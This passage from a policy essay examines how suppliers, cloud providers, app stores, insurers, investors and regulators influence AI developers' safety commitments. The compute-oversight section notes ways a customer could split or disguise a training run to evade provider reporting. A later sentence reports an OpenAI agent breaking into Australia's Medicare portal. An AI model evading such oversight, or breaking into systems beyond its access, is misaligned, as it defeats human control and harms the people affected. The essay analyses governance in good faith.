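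Several suppliers also finance Anthropic, on terms that reward growth. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in stages that depend on computing-capacity milestones, according to Mint's *Explained*.

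As reported, these are ordinary commercial conditions that don't prohibit Anthropic from delaying a model. But a long delay that reduced revenue could make its financing more expensive. Amazon can exert this kind of pressure without a vote or a board seat.

Cloud companies could also make restraint costly by reducing an AI developer's sales. Sales through cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic warns that these companies could favour their own models. A cloud company could do so if Anthropic held back a model that cloud customers wanted, even if the company did not object to Anthropic's reasons.

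Anthropic has committed to paying for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, but a training pause currently costs it less than those commitments suggest. It treats its computing power as one shared pool, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of it went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. While customers want more than Anthropic can supply, it can use chips left idle by a pause to serve them. It postponed its next training run on 30 November despite its commitments. If demand fell, a pause would become much more expensive, because Anthropic would be paying for idle chips.

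Accounts of the contracts cover price, delivery and cancellation. They don't mention any safety conditions, or any case where a supplier got a developer to change a safety commitment. This is weak evidence that none exist, since much of what suppliers and developers discuss is private. At least one example suggests that a supplier's investment doesn't stop a developer from publicly opposing what the supplier wants. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

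### Cloud providers as checkpoints

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues propose a more systematic role for cloud companies. Governments would require them to help oversee AI, much as banks must help detect money laundering. A provider would check the identity of anyone renting a very large amount of computing power, keep records of what they rented and report large training runs. It would also secure its own infrastructure, and it could suspend service to customers who broke the rules.

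Cloud providers can do much of this without reading a customer's code or data. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a figure the US government used in 2023. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. Reaching the threshold in 100 days would take about 29,000 of these chips, and any provider would notice that much usage in its billing records.

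A bill shows the size of a job but not its purpose. The same 29,000 chips could be used to answer customers' questions instead of to train a model, and a large training run isn't necessarily dangerous. A customer could also divide the work among several providers so that none sees all of it, although this makes training harder. Heim and colleagues discuss technical ways to distinguish training from other work, but a customer might disguise a training run to avoid detection.

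Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI are also among the largest AI developers, so they would be reporting on themselves as well as on competitors. Anthropic, another of the largest, is moving some of its work out of the cloud to chips it leases directly and houses in dedicated data centres. A reporting rule that covered only cloud companies would therefore miss a growing share of Anthropic's computing power.

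The proposal to make cloud companies check their customers came closest to becoming law in 2024. Under President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, a bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers and be able to shut down their work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The narrower AI safety law he signed a year later, SB 53, left this requirement out.

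Neither requirement took effect, so neither could change a developer's safety commitments. Cloud companies could adopt some of the checks voluntarily. But a company that reported its customers' training runs without a legal duty might break its confidentiality promises, and it could easily lose business to a provider that asked fewer questions.

### The calls to remove Grok and X

Apple and Google control the stores through which most people install phone apps. On 9 January 2026, US senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked both companies to remove X and Grok over sexual images made with Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the same images in the next two days, and a coalition of advocacy groups repeated the senators' demand on 14 January.

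Both stores already had rules against such content. The senators also pointed out that the two companies had recently removed apps for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after pressure from the Trump administration. Those removals showed that the companies could remove an app quickly when they wanted to.

Apple and Google left X and Grok in their stores, but Apple told the senators in a letter, later reported by NBC News, that it had privately pressed the developers. Apple had found that both apps broke its rules. It accepted the changes to X but rejected an update to Grok as inadequate and warned that it could remove Grok. It approved a later version after further changes.

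This is the clearest known case of a supplier obtaining a safeguard. Apple could inspect the app, ask for a specific change and make a credible threat. Governments that were blocking or investigating Grok at the time share the credit. The safeguard limited what users could generate but did not affect how Musk's company tested its models for more dangerous capabilities.

Apple had a reason to avoid publicly removing Grok. Musk's companies had sued it in August 2025, alleging that it favoured ChatGPT in its store, and could have cited the removal as further evidence. Google had a conflict of interest too, because its Gemini competes with Grok, and a store that removes a rival's app will look as if it is protecting its own business even when it has a good reason.

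In January 2021 Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores over posts that encouraged violence around the attack on the US Capitol, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline for about a month. It returned to Apple's store in May with stricter moderation on iPhones, but some of the posts hidden there remained visible elsewhere. If Apple had removed the Grok app, users could likewise have gone to Grok's website. An app store has the most leverage over a product that people use mainly on their phones, and very little over a developer that sells mostly to businesses.

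### How insurance could reward safeguards

An insurer can make a developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a $500 million claim. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and the insurer might charge $14 million to cover its costs and earn a profit. If a safeguard halved the chance of a claim, the premium could fall to $7 million. The developer would have a financial reason to adopt the safeguard if it cost less than the $7 million a year saved on the premium.

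The insurer can also exclude certain losses. If the policy didn't cover models released without outside testing, a developer that skipped the testing would have to pay the whole $500 million itself. Or the insurer can require the developer to keep doing something to stay covered, such as reporting incidents within a few days.

All of this requires insurers to know which safeguards work and to be able to check them. Cyber insurers managed this to some extent after heavy ransomware losses around 2020, when many began requiring customers to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). That precaution was cheap and easy for insurers to ask about. A good test of whether a model will deceive its operators would be much harder to specify.

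Insurers may also have too little reason to find out which precautions work. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do less to reduce risk than their supporters claim. An insurer that pays for this research can't easily stop its competitors from using the results. It may also lose customers to competitors that demand fewer precautions.

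### Exclusions and new policies

Many insurers have limited their exposure to AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion covered almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies.

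A blanket exclusion doesn't reward safeguards, because it denies cover to careful and careless companies alike. It could still affect developers indirectly. A bank that can no longer insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may ask the developer to cover the losses, which would give the developer more reason to prevent those mistakes.

Other insurers have started selling AI cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out if an AI system performs much worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, certifies AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges cover for those that pass. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced such cover for its voice agents in February 2026. A company that undergoes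 testing to get insurance has made a kind of safety commitment, but it concerns how a product behaves with customers, not whether a frontier model is safe to build.

There is no well-known case of a frontier developer changing a safety commitment because an insurer asked. Policies are private, so this could have happened without becoming public. But the amounts involved suggest that insurers have little leverage over the largest developers. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. A company that can pay that much can go without a $300 million policy if it dislikes the insurer's conditions.

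### Losses that are hard to insure

Insurance works best when many customers face independent risks. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million to an AI failure in a given year. It expects to pay $100 million in claims. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of total claims is about $31 million, so an insurer with $500 million available is very unlikely to run out.

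But if all 1,000 businesses use the same model, one flaw could affect them all. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance each year that every business loses $10 million at once, and otherwise no losses. The insurer would still pay an average of $100 million a year, but a bad year would cost $10 billion and bankrupt it. Insurers therefore limit how much of this risk they take on, or exclude it. In 2022, Lloyd's similarly told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber insurance policies.

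Insurers also find it hard to price a kind of accident that has never happened. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion AI accident at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100, the expected yearly loss is $10 million on the first estimate and $1 billion on the second. Years without an accident would do little to settle the disagreement, since both experts expect most years to pass without one. New models could also change the odds before insurers had learned much about older models.

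Even an insurer with perfect information would not charge for the full cost of a catastrophe, because policies have limits. If a policy pays at most $300 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. It therefore has no financial reason to reward a safeguard that would only reduce the damage from $1 trillion to $1 billion.

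## How do these parties' incentives differ from a regulator's?

Like insurers, other outside parties have a reason to ignore part of the harm a developer could do, and which part depends on what they own, buy or sell. A regulator is supposed to consider harm to everyone in its country, though it may do so badly.

| Party | Whose losses it counts | Over what period | What it gains from speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
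| Investor with a large stake in one developer | Its own, up to the value of the stake | Until it expects to sell | A higher share price sooner |
| Owner of shares in every listed company | Its own, across all those companies | Decades, but at a steep discount | Gains at the developer and at firms that supply or use AI |
| Business customer | Its own, including claims from its customers | The contract, or until it can switch | Better models, perhaps before its competitors |
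| Chip or cloud supplier | Its own, mainly unpaid bills and lost orders | The contract, up to about ten years | More sales |
| Insurer | Its own, up to the policy limits | Usually a year, until renewal | New premiums, but also risks it can't yet price |
| Foreign government | Its residents' | Often until the next election | Better services, local investment |
| Home regulator | Its residents', whether or not they use AI | As long as the law requires, though elections shorten it | Little itself, but its government may want to beat other countries |

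### An invented example

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model. The release would add 1% to its value, or $10 billion, but it carries a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster that would destroy the developer and do $5 trillion of harm to others. Other listed companies would suffer $3 trillion of that harm, and households, private firms and governments would suffer the remaining $2 trillion.

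Society's expected loss is 1/200 of $6 trillion, or $30 billion, while the developer gains $10 billion. This leaves out the benefits to users. If those benefits were worth more than $20 billion, society would be better off with the release.

| | Gain | Expected loss | Risk at which the two are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the developer's shareholders | $10 billion | $5 billion | 1 in 100 |
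| Investor with a $20 billion stake and no other shares | $200 million | $100 million | 1 in 100 |
| Owner of 0.5% of every listed company | $50 million | $100 million | 1 in 400 |
| Society, without users' benefits | $10 billion | $30 billion | 1 in 600 |

The investor with the $20 billion stake favours the release. The diversified owner, which holds 0.5% of every company, opposes it because it expects to lose only $25 million on the developer but another $75 million on its other shares. If the risk were 1 in 500, however, the diversified owner would favour the release even though it would still cost society more than the developer gained.

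The law could correct a developer's incentives by making it pay for the harm, but not if the disaster has destroyed the developer. Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, describe the same problem at large banks, whose failure damages the wider economy. They add that courts rarely award compensation for purely financial losses, and that governments tend to rescue banks before the full damage occurs. Victims of an AI accident might find it easier to sue if they suffered physical harm, but they would still need a solvent company to collect from.

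### The universal-owner argument

A universal owner is an investor that holds shares across the whole market. Coffee (2021), in *The Future of Disclosure*, expects such investors to resist companies that impose costs on other companies, for "entirely rational reasons". A universal owner has a financial reason to want a safer developer, because it also owns shares in many of the companies that an accident would hurt.

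Armour and Gordon apply this reasoning to banks. Shareholders can usually protect themselves from one company's failure by owning shares in many others, so they can tolerate a lot of risk at each. This doesn't work if one company's failure damages the others. Diversified shareholders should then want a bank to take less risk than would maximise that bank's share price. In the 2008 financial crisis, the banks whose executives had the strongest incentives to raise the share price took the greatest risks and suffered the greatest losses.

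Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, says a universal owner would act to prevent a harm only if its share of the cost were lower than its share of the benefit. In her example, BlackRock, the largest fund manager, would lose $6.3 billion if it forced Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40% and their share prices fell by 20%. It would avoid an estimated $9.7 billion of damage to its other holdings, based on a standard climate model run over 100 years. Condon calls this an oversimplification, but it shows that an investor could gain by making a company it owns less profitable.

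Some large investors have behaved roughly as the argument predicts. By 2019, 360 of them, with $34 trillion in assets, had pledged to press companies for emissions targets through the Climate Action 100+ campaign. Condon also finds that shareholders with concentrated holdings supported climate proposals less than diversified institutions did. If the proposals simply made the companies more valuable, both groups should have supported them.

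If universal owners did act, they would have a lot of votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the three largest managers of index funds, which hold every share in a market index. Together they are the largest shareholder in 88% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to estimates cited by ProMarket (2022).

But even a universal owner doesn't own the whole economy. In the invented example, it ignores the $2 trillion of harm outside the stock market. It opposes the release only because other listed companies would lose more than $1 trillion. If they lost less than that, it would favour the release, however much everyone else lost.

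A universal owner may also have a large stake in AI companies. Seven large companies with heavy exposure to AI make up roughly 35% of the S&P 500, according to Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026). If the release in the example also added more than $10 billion to the value of chip makers, cloud companies and other listed firms, the universal owner would gain at least another $50 million and would no longer object. Society would still lose unless the total gain reached $30 billion, the size of the expected loss.

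### Why universal owners may not act

Most people who own the whole market do so through a fund, and the fund's manager decides how to vote the shares and what to demand of companies. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, show how little the manager gains from doing this well. Suppose a fund has $1 billion in a company and could raise the value of that stake by 0.1% through better oversight. The fund's investors would gain $1 million, so they would want the manager to spend up to that amount. A manager who charges 0.5% of assets would collect only $5,000 of the gain, so the manager has no financial reason to spend more than that.

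The three largest managers charge even less, between 0.10% and 0.25% on average in Bebchuk and Hirst's data. Stopping the release in the invented example would be worth $50 million to the owner of 0.5% of the market. If that owner were a group of index funds charging 0.1%, their manager would gain about $50,000, a sixth of the annual cost Bebchuk and Hirst assume for one employee working on oversight.

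Free-riding makes this worse. Any other fund that tracks the same index gets the same benefit without paying for the work, so a manager who improves a company can't win customers from competitors by showing better returns. In 2017, none of the three managers spent more than about $4,000, or three and a half days of one person's time, on overseeing each $1 billion invested. BlackRock had 33 people to oversee holdings in more than 17,000 companies. The three managers' teams were growing, but even ten times as many people could not have examined a developer's safety tests closely with so many companies to oversee.

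Bebchuk and Hirst acknowledge that a sense of duty can make managers do more than their fees justify, and that some customers choose a fund partly by how responsibly it votes. Pension funds are better placed, because they invest for their own members and don't depend on fees from competing products. Some institutional investors are interested in AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on roundtables with 62 such investors from 12 countries, though it notes that people working on AI governance have paid little attention to what investors could do.

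An asset manager may also have to choose between its customers. Tallarita (2021), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, points out that one firm may run both an energy fund and a global fund, whose investors want opposite climate policies. A firm that runs a technology fund alongside a global fund would have the same problem if it pressed AI developers to slow down. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts that managing companies to benefit the whole portfolio would bring even diversified investors a net gain.

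Antitrust law is another obstacle. An investor with shares in every AI developer could profit from a slowdown that did nothing for safety, because companies that compete less can spend less and charge more. Regulators and courts therefore have reason to be suspicious if shareholders press competitors to slow down together. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in August 2025.

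An investor who asks one developer for better testing runs little risk of such a lawsuit. Asking every developer to delay is much riskier legally, but it best prevents business from moving to a less careful rival.

Political risk also discourages fund managers from challenging companies. Bebchuk and Hirst predicted that the largest managers would defer to company executives, partly to avoid a backlash against their own power. In February 2024, after Republican politicians had attacked the investor campaign Climate Action 100+, State Street left it and BlackRock scaled back its membership.

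Finally, founders can outvote all other shareholders at Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic's co-founders can do so on general matters, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. A founder whose fortune is mostly in one company is in much the same position as the investor with the $20 billion stake. *Controlling Externalities* (2021), a study of how ownership affects harm to other firms, concludes that controlling shareholders typically have little financial incentive to consider such harm, and that this strengthens the case for government regulation.

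### Regulators by the same standard

Regulators also have incentives, and the companies they oversee try to influence them, so it would be unfair to compare real investors with an ideal regulator. Regulatory capture, in which an interest group bends a public authority's decisions to its own benefit, can happen without bribery. Officials who know less than developers about AI have to ask for advice, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the dominant technology companies able to give it have their own interests.

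The invented example shows why capture is likely. The developer's shareholders expect to gain $5 billion from the release, so they would profit from spending anything less than that to stop a regulator from blocking it. The people who would bear the outside harm have $25 billion at stake, but that is only about $3 for each person in the world, too little to make most of them write a letter. Armour and Gordon warn that managers who aim only to maximise the share price may find political influence the cheapest way to deal with a safety rule. Pressure from investors can therefore weaken regulation as well as a developer's own safety commitments.

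The research on AI describes methods of influence better than it measures their effects. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts. Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over which issues reach the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined news coverage around large international AI events. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found methods similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. It is hard to tell from interviews or news stories what a law would have contained without the companies' involvement.

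Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, predicts pressure from schools, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose income AI threatens. They could use safety as an argument for rules that mainly protect their jobs. Even without lobbying, regulators may be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for allowing an accident than for delaying a useful product.

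Elections put pressure on officials from both supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation. In the American congressional elections of November 2026, Public First, which favours stricter regulation and is backed by Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal rules and is backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won and two were in races still too close to call.

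These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its $8 million may have helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a primary where Public First spent $15 million supporting him. It also spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) calls this the AI groups' biggest bet of the general election.

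Voters can limit the political influence that money buys. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would harm society more than help it, and that the AI groups had already changed tactics in response to a backlash in both parties. But NDTV Profit links the rise in public concern to data centres and cyberattacks, which people can see. Politicians get less credit for preventing a disaster that voters never knew was possible.

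Governments are also slow to acquire expertise. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Britain hired specialists for its AI Security Institute faster than that, but it did so without waiting for legal powers.

National rivalry can make a regulator ignore harm much as an investor does. Suppose the home regulator in the invented example counts only its own residents, and all the developer's shareholders live there. It would approve the release if less than $1 trillion of the $5 trillion in outside harm fell at home. It might even approve a release that mainly endangered its own people if it believed a foreign rival would soon release an equally dangerous model. Nepal News' *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (2026), a commentary, considers government an unpromising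 lever because AI crosses borders and needs rules that many countries agree on.

A regulator can therefore make the same mistake as an investor, but a legislature can order the regulator to count harm to people who own no shares, fund it to hire experts, and forbid its staff to take jobs with developers soon after they leave. An investor that ignores harm to strangers is usually doing what its clients pay it to do.

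### Which harms outside parties have reason to prevent

Outside parties' interests are closest to the public's when a harm is visible, likely to happen soon and small enough for someone to pay for or insure. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 5 chance of doing $20 billion of damage to customers' files within a year. A developer worth $1 trillion could compensate them, so it would expect to pay $4 billion on average and would want to fix the flaw if the repair cost less than that. Its customers, investors and insurers would want the flaw fixed too. The sexual images that people made with Grok were easy to see, and Apple and several governments demanded changes within weeks.

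Rare disasters are different because people learn from experience to ignore them. A developer that made 20 releases like the one in the invented example would have a 90% chance of causing no disaster. If none occurred, an investor who judged by results would see 20 gains and no losses, and might well conclude that the critics had exaggerated the danger. Voters could easily make the same mistake.

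Outside parties can lose no more than they have at stake, however large the disaster is. If the harm outside the stock market in the example were $20 trillion instead of $2 trillion, society's expected loss would rise from $30 billion to $120 billion, but neither investor's figures would change.

Investors also give little weight to distant losses. Tallarita imagines a fund that owns 1% of the economy and could prevent $1 trillion of losses in 2150. The fund would pay up to $777 million today at a discount rate of 2% a year, which many experts consider right for society, but no more than $1.6 million at 7%, roughly the rate private investors use. Discounting matters less if the worst AI accidents are likely to come soon, since a loss ten years away counts for about half its full amount even at 7%.

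## When is such pressure legitimate?

The diversified investor in the invented example opposed a dangerous release only to protect its own portfolio. An outside party may have no right to insist on a decision even when that decision is the correct one.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it does. Mitchell and his colleagues used the word in a sense closer to the sociological one, but whether outside pressure is justified is a normative question.

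Most outside parties don't claim a right to rule. According to Buchanan and Keohane, people subject to a legitimate institution have a "content-independent" reason to follow its rules, one that doesn't depend on whether a particular rule is good. A developer has such a reason to obey a law on incident reporting, but not to obey a customer who wants incident reports, although the customer is free to cancel. The customer only has to justify applying pressure, which is easier than justifying a right to be obeyed. But if a developer can't realistically refuse a demand, the demand works much like a law, and the party making it needs a better justification.

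### Who decides and who benefits

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced the distinction between input and output legitimacy in 1970, though he is usually cited for his 1999 book *Governing in Europe*. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) explains the distinction through Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Government by the people (input) means that binding decisions come from the preferences of those they bind. Government for the people (output) means that decisions serve the common interest and solve problems that people can't solve individually, through markets or by voluntary cooperation.

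Outside parties do badly by the input standard, since nobody elected Microsoft or SoftBank to decide how OpenAI should be governed. Their defenders therefore have to rely on Scharpf's output standard, which requires more than making AI safer. It also requires the courts, individual rights and elections that keep people in power from using that power for their own benefit. A fund manager who stops a dangerous release has produced a good result, but no institution makes the manager consider the public next time.

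Scharpf also worries about people who live with the effects of decisions made elsewhere. His example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for those rates. Australians were in a similar position when OpenAI's agent broke into their Medicare portal.

Many political theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This principle supports Australia's and Hugging Face's claims to be heard. It gives less support to investors, who chose to risk their money and whose leverage depends on how much they have, not on how badly an accident would hurt them. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle, taken literally, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, since nearly any decision might affect nearly anyone. Buchanan and Keohane look for other ways to hold powerful institutions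 accountable. They do not require everyone affected to participate, at least for now, because no global electorate exists.

### Standards for rule-makers without voters

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a review of research on organisations, distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy if it serves its audience's interests, moral legitimacy if the audience approves of it on principle, and cognitive legitimacy if people understand it and take it for granted.

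In 2002 the political scientist Benjamin Cashore applied these categories to forest certification, in which private bodies set standards for logging and retailers favour wood that meets them. *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) treats such schemes as governance that gets its authority from the supply chain instead of the state. A logging company may join for a pragmatic reason, such as keeping a large retailer as a customer, and only later come to think that the standard deserves to be obeyed.

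Cognitive legitimacy helps explain why some pressure on AI developers attracts little comment. Few people question a bank's right to send a security questionnaire, or an investor's right to want faster growth. If a cloud company asked to see a developer's tests for biological risks, it would probably have to justify the request. Yet the investor's request for faster growth could do more to change a safety commitment. Suchman's categories describe what audiences accept, and audiences may accept a demand mainly because it is familiar.

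Buchanan and Keohane propose a moral standard. They wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for many countries but have no voters of their own. They presume that such a body needs the continuing consent of democratic states, and they add three substantive criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights.
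- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must broadly match its stated goals and procedures.

A body that meets more of these criteria, or meets them more fully, has a better claim to legitimacy, but one that fails a criterion may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. Keohane later adapted the standards to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. Frontier AI partly shares this problem, since American developers affect people in every country and no government has authority over all the effects.

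The two authors also break accountability into three parts: standards to meet, information about whether someone has met them, and the ability to penalise failure. They warn that an institution can have all three and still answer to the wrong people. Their example is the World Bank, which was highly accountable, but to its largest donors. Large asset managers similarly answer to clients and regulators for how they handle money, but nobody can penalise them for ignoring harm to strangers.

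Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the three criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest looking at how it treats requests for information. They compare the outsider to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The comparison applies equally to a developer that turns away evaluators and to an investor that presses for changes in private and won't disclose its terms.

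### Persuasion, offers and threats

Persuasion changes a developer's view of the facts or of what is right, while offers and threats change what it gains or loses by refusing. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by comparing a proposal with what would otherwise have happened. An offer would make the recipient better off than that baseline if it accepts, and a threat would make it worse off than the baseline if it refuses.

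The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for a favour. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is morally owed.

SoftBank's condition in 2025 was an offer by either baseline, because OpenAI had no prior claim to the money. If SoftBank had promised the money without conditions and added the deadline later, the condition would have been a threat. Microsoft's 2023 proposal to hire OpenAI's staff was an offer to the staff, but it left the board much worse off if the board refused to give way.

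Threats are not always wrong. A customer that threatens to leave unless a developer improves its testing is only threatening to do something it has a right to do. But that alone doesn't justify a threat, because blackmail can also involve threatening something lawful, such as revealing an affair. It would likewise be wrong for an investor to threaten to publish an executive's private messages unless the company dropped a safety test, even if publication were legal.

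American law draws a stricter line for officials. Under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, they may argue for their views but may not coerce private parties into suppressing someone else's. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) summarises the leading early case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for young people. It told them that the police also had the lists and that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to check how they had responded. The commission had banned nothing, but the Supreme Court held that it was running a "system of informal censorship".

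The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). As New York's superintendent of financial services, Maria Vullo could investigate and fine insurers. The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that after a 2018 school shooting she told an insurer it could avoid liability for unrelated violations if it stopped covering gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", as quoted in the Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*.

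The Court ruled on untested allegations, which Vullo's lawyer called false, according to the ABA Journal. The NRA established a principle, but the appeals court dismissed its suit in 2025.

Courts use four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. The Court said the insurer could have understood Vullo's alleged proposal as "a threat or an inducement", and either could be coercive. This fits Nozick's moral baseline, because a company is owed even-handed enforcement of the law. An official who offers to overlook a violation in return for a political favour is therefore also threatening to enforce the law selectively.

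The three senators who asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok in January 2026 were probably persuading rather than coercing. Individual senators can write sharp letters and propose laws, but they can't fine or prosecute an app store. The Trump administration had more direct power over the same companies when it pressed them to remove apps that let users report sightings of immigration officers. The Court observed in *Vullo* that people feel less free to ignore an official with greater and more direct authority over them.

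The rule protects speech, so it might not help a developer if an official warned insurers that the company was failing to isolate its tests. It also doesn't restrict private parties. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a nonviolent boycott of white merchants in Mississippi by Black residents demanding equal treatment. Citizens may therefore urge one another to stop dealing with a company because of its politics, even though an official with power over the company's business partners may not pressure them to stop.

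### Should a boycott follow democratic procedure?

The usual defence of boycotts starts from free choice. Nobody has to subscribe to OpenAI's services, and if users may cancel for a reason as minor as a slow app, they may also cancel because of the company's military work.

The philosopher Waheed Hussain challenged this view in *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012). His criticism concerned buying or refusing to buy in order to give others an incentive to change their conduct, which he called social change ethical consumerism. He did not object to people who simply want no part in something they think wrong.

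Hussain argued that it matters how a society changes, as well as what it changes into. If a rich man bribed politicians to spend more on healthcare for the poor, the policy might be good, but he would have denied everyone else a say in it. Society creates and maintains markets, so it may limit how people use the power that markets give them. Consumers who want to change how others behave should therefore act as if they were helping to make a law.

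Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote his six conditions for doing this permissibly. The campaign against ChatGPT in March 2026, after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, would meet some of them:

| Hussain's condition | The ChatGPT boycott |
| --- | --- |
| It deprives nobody of basic liberties | Met, since OpenAI and the Pentagon lost no basic liberty |
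| It advances a reasonable conception of the common good | Met, since people of many political views want limits on surveillance |
| The formal democratic process has not already addressed the issue | Disputed, since surveillance laws exist but mostly predate current AI |
| A representative and deliberative process guides it | Doubtful, since users mostly cancelled individually |
| It produces standards that could become law | Partly met, since a legislature could adopt limits like those OpenAI added |
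| It raises awareness and, if necessary, puts the issue on the legislative agenda | Met for awareness |

Hussain exempted people who buy only on price and quality. Their choices also reshape society, but he thought markets needed such choices to produce exchanges that leave some people better off and nobody worse off. He thought these gains were large enough to justify doing without democratic procedure.

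Fink and Schubert object to this exemption. Someone who uses purchases to violate a supplier's freedom of expression could escape Hussain's conditions by ceasing to care about anything but price, and it seems odd that becoming more selfish could improve someone's moral position. They also argue that motive is a poor guide to effects. A single ethical purchase usually changes nothing, while a purchase made only for price can pollute a town's drinking water. And since Hussain admitted that ordinary buying creates new kinds of work and even new cities, his reasoning implies both that it is subject to democratic duties and that it is exempt from them.

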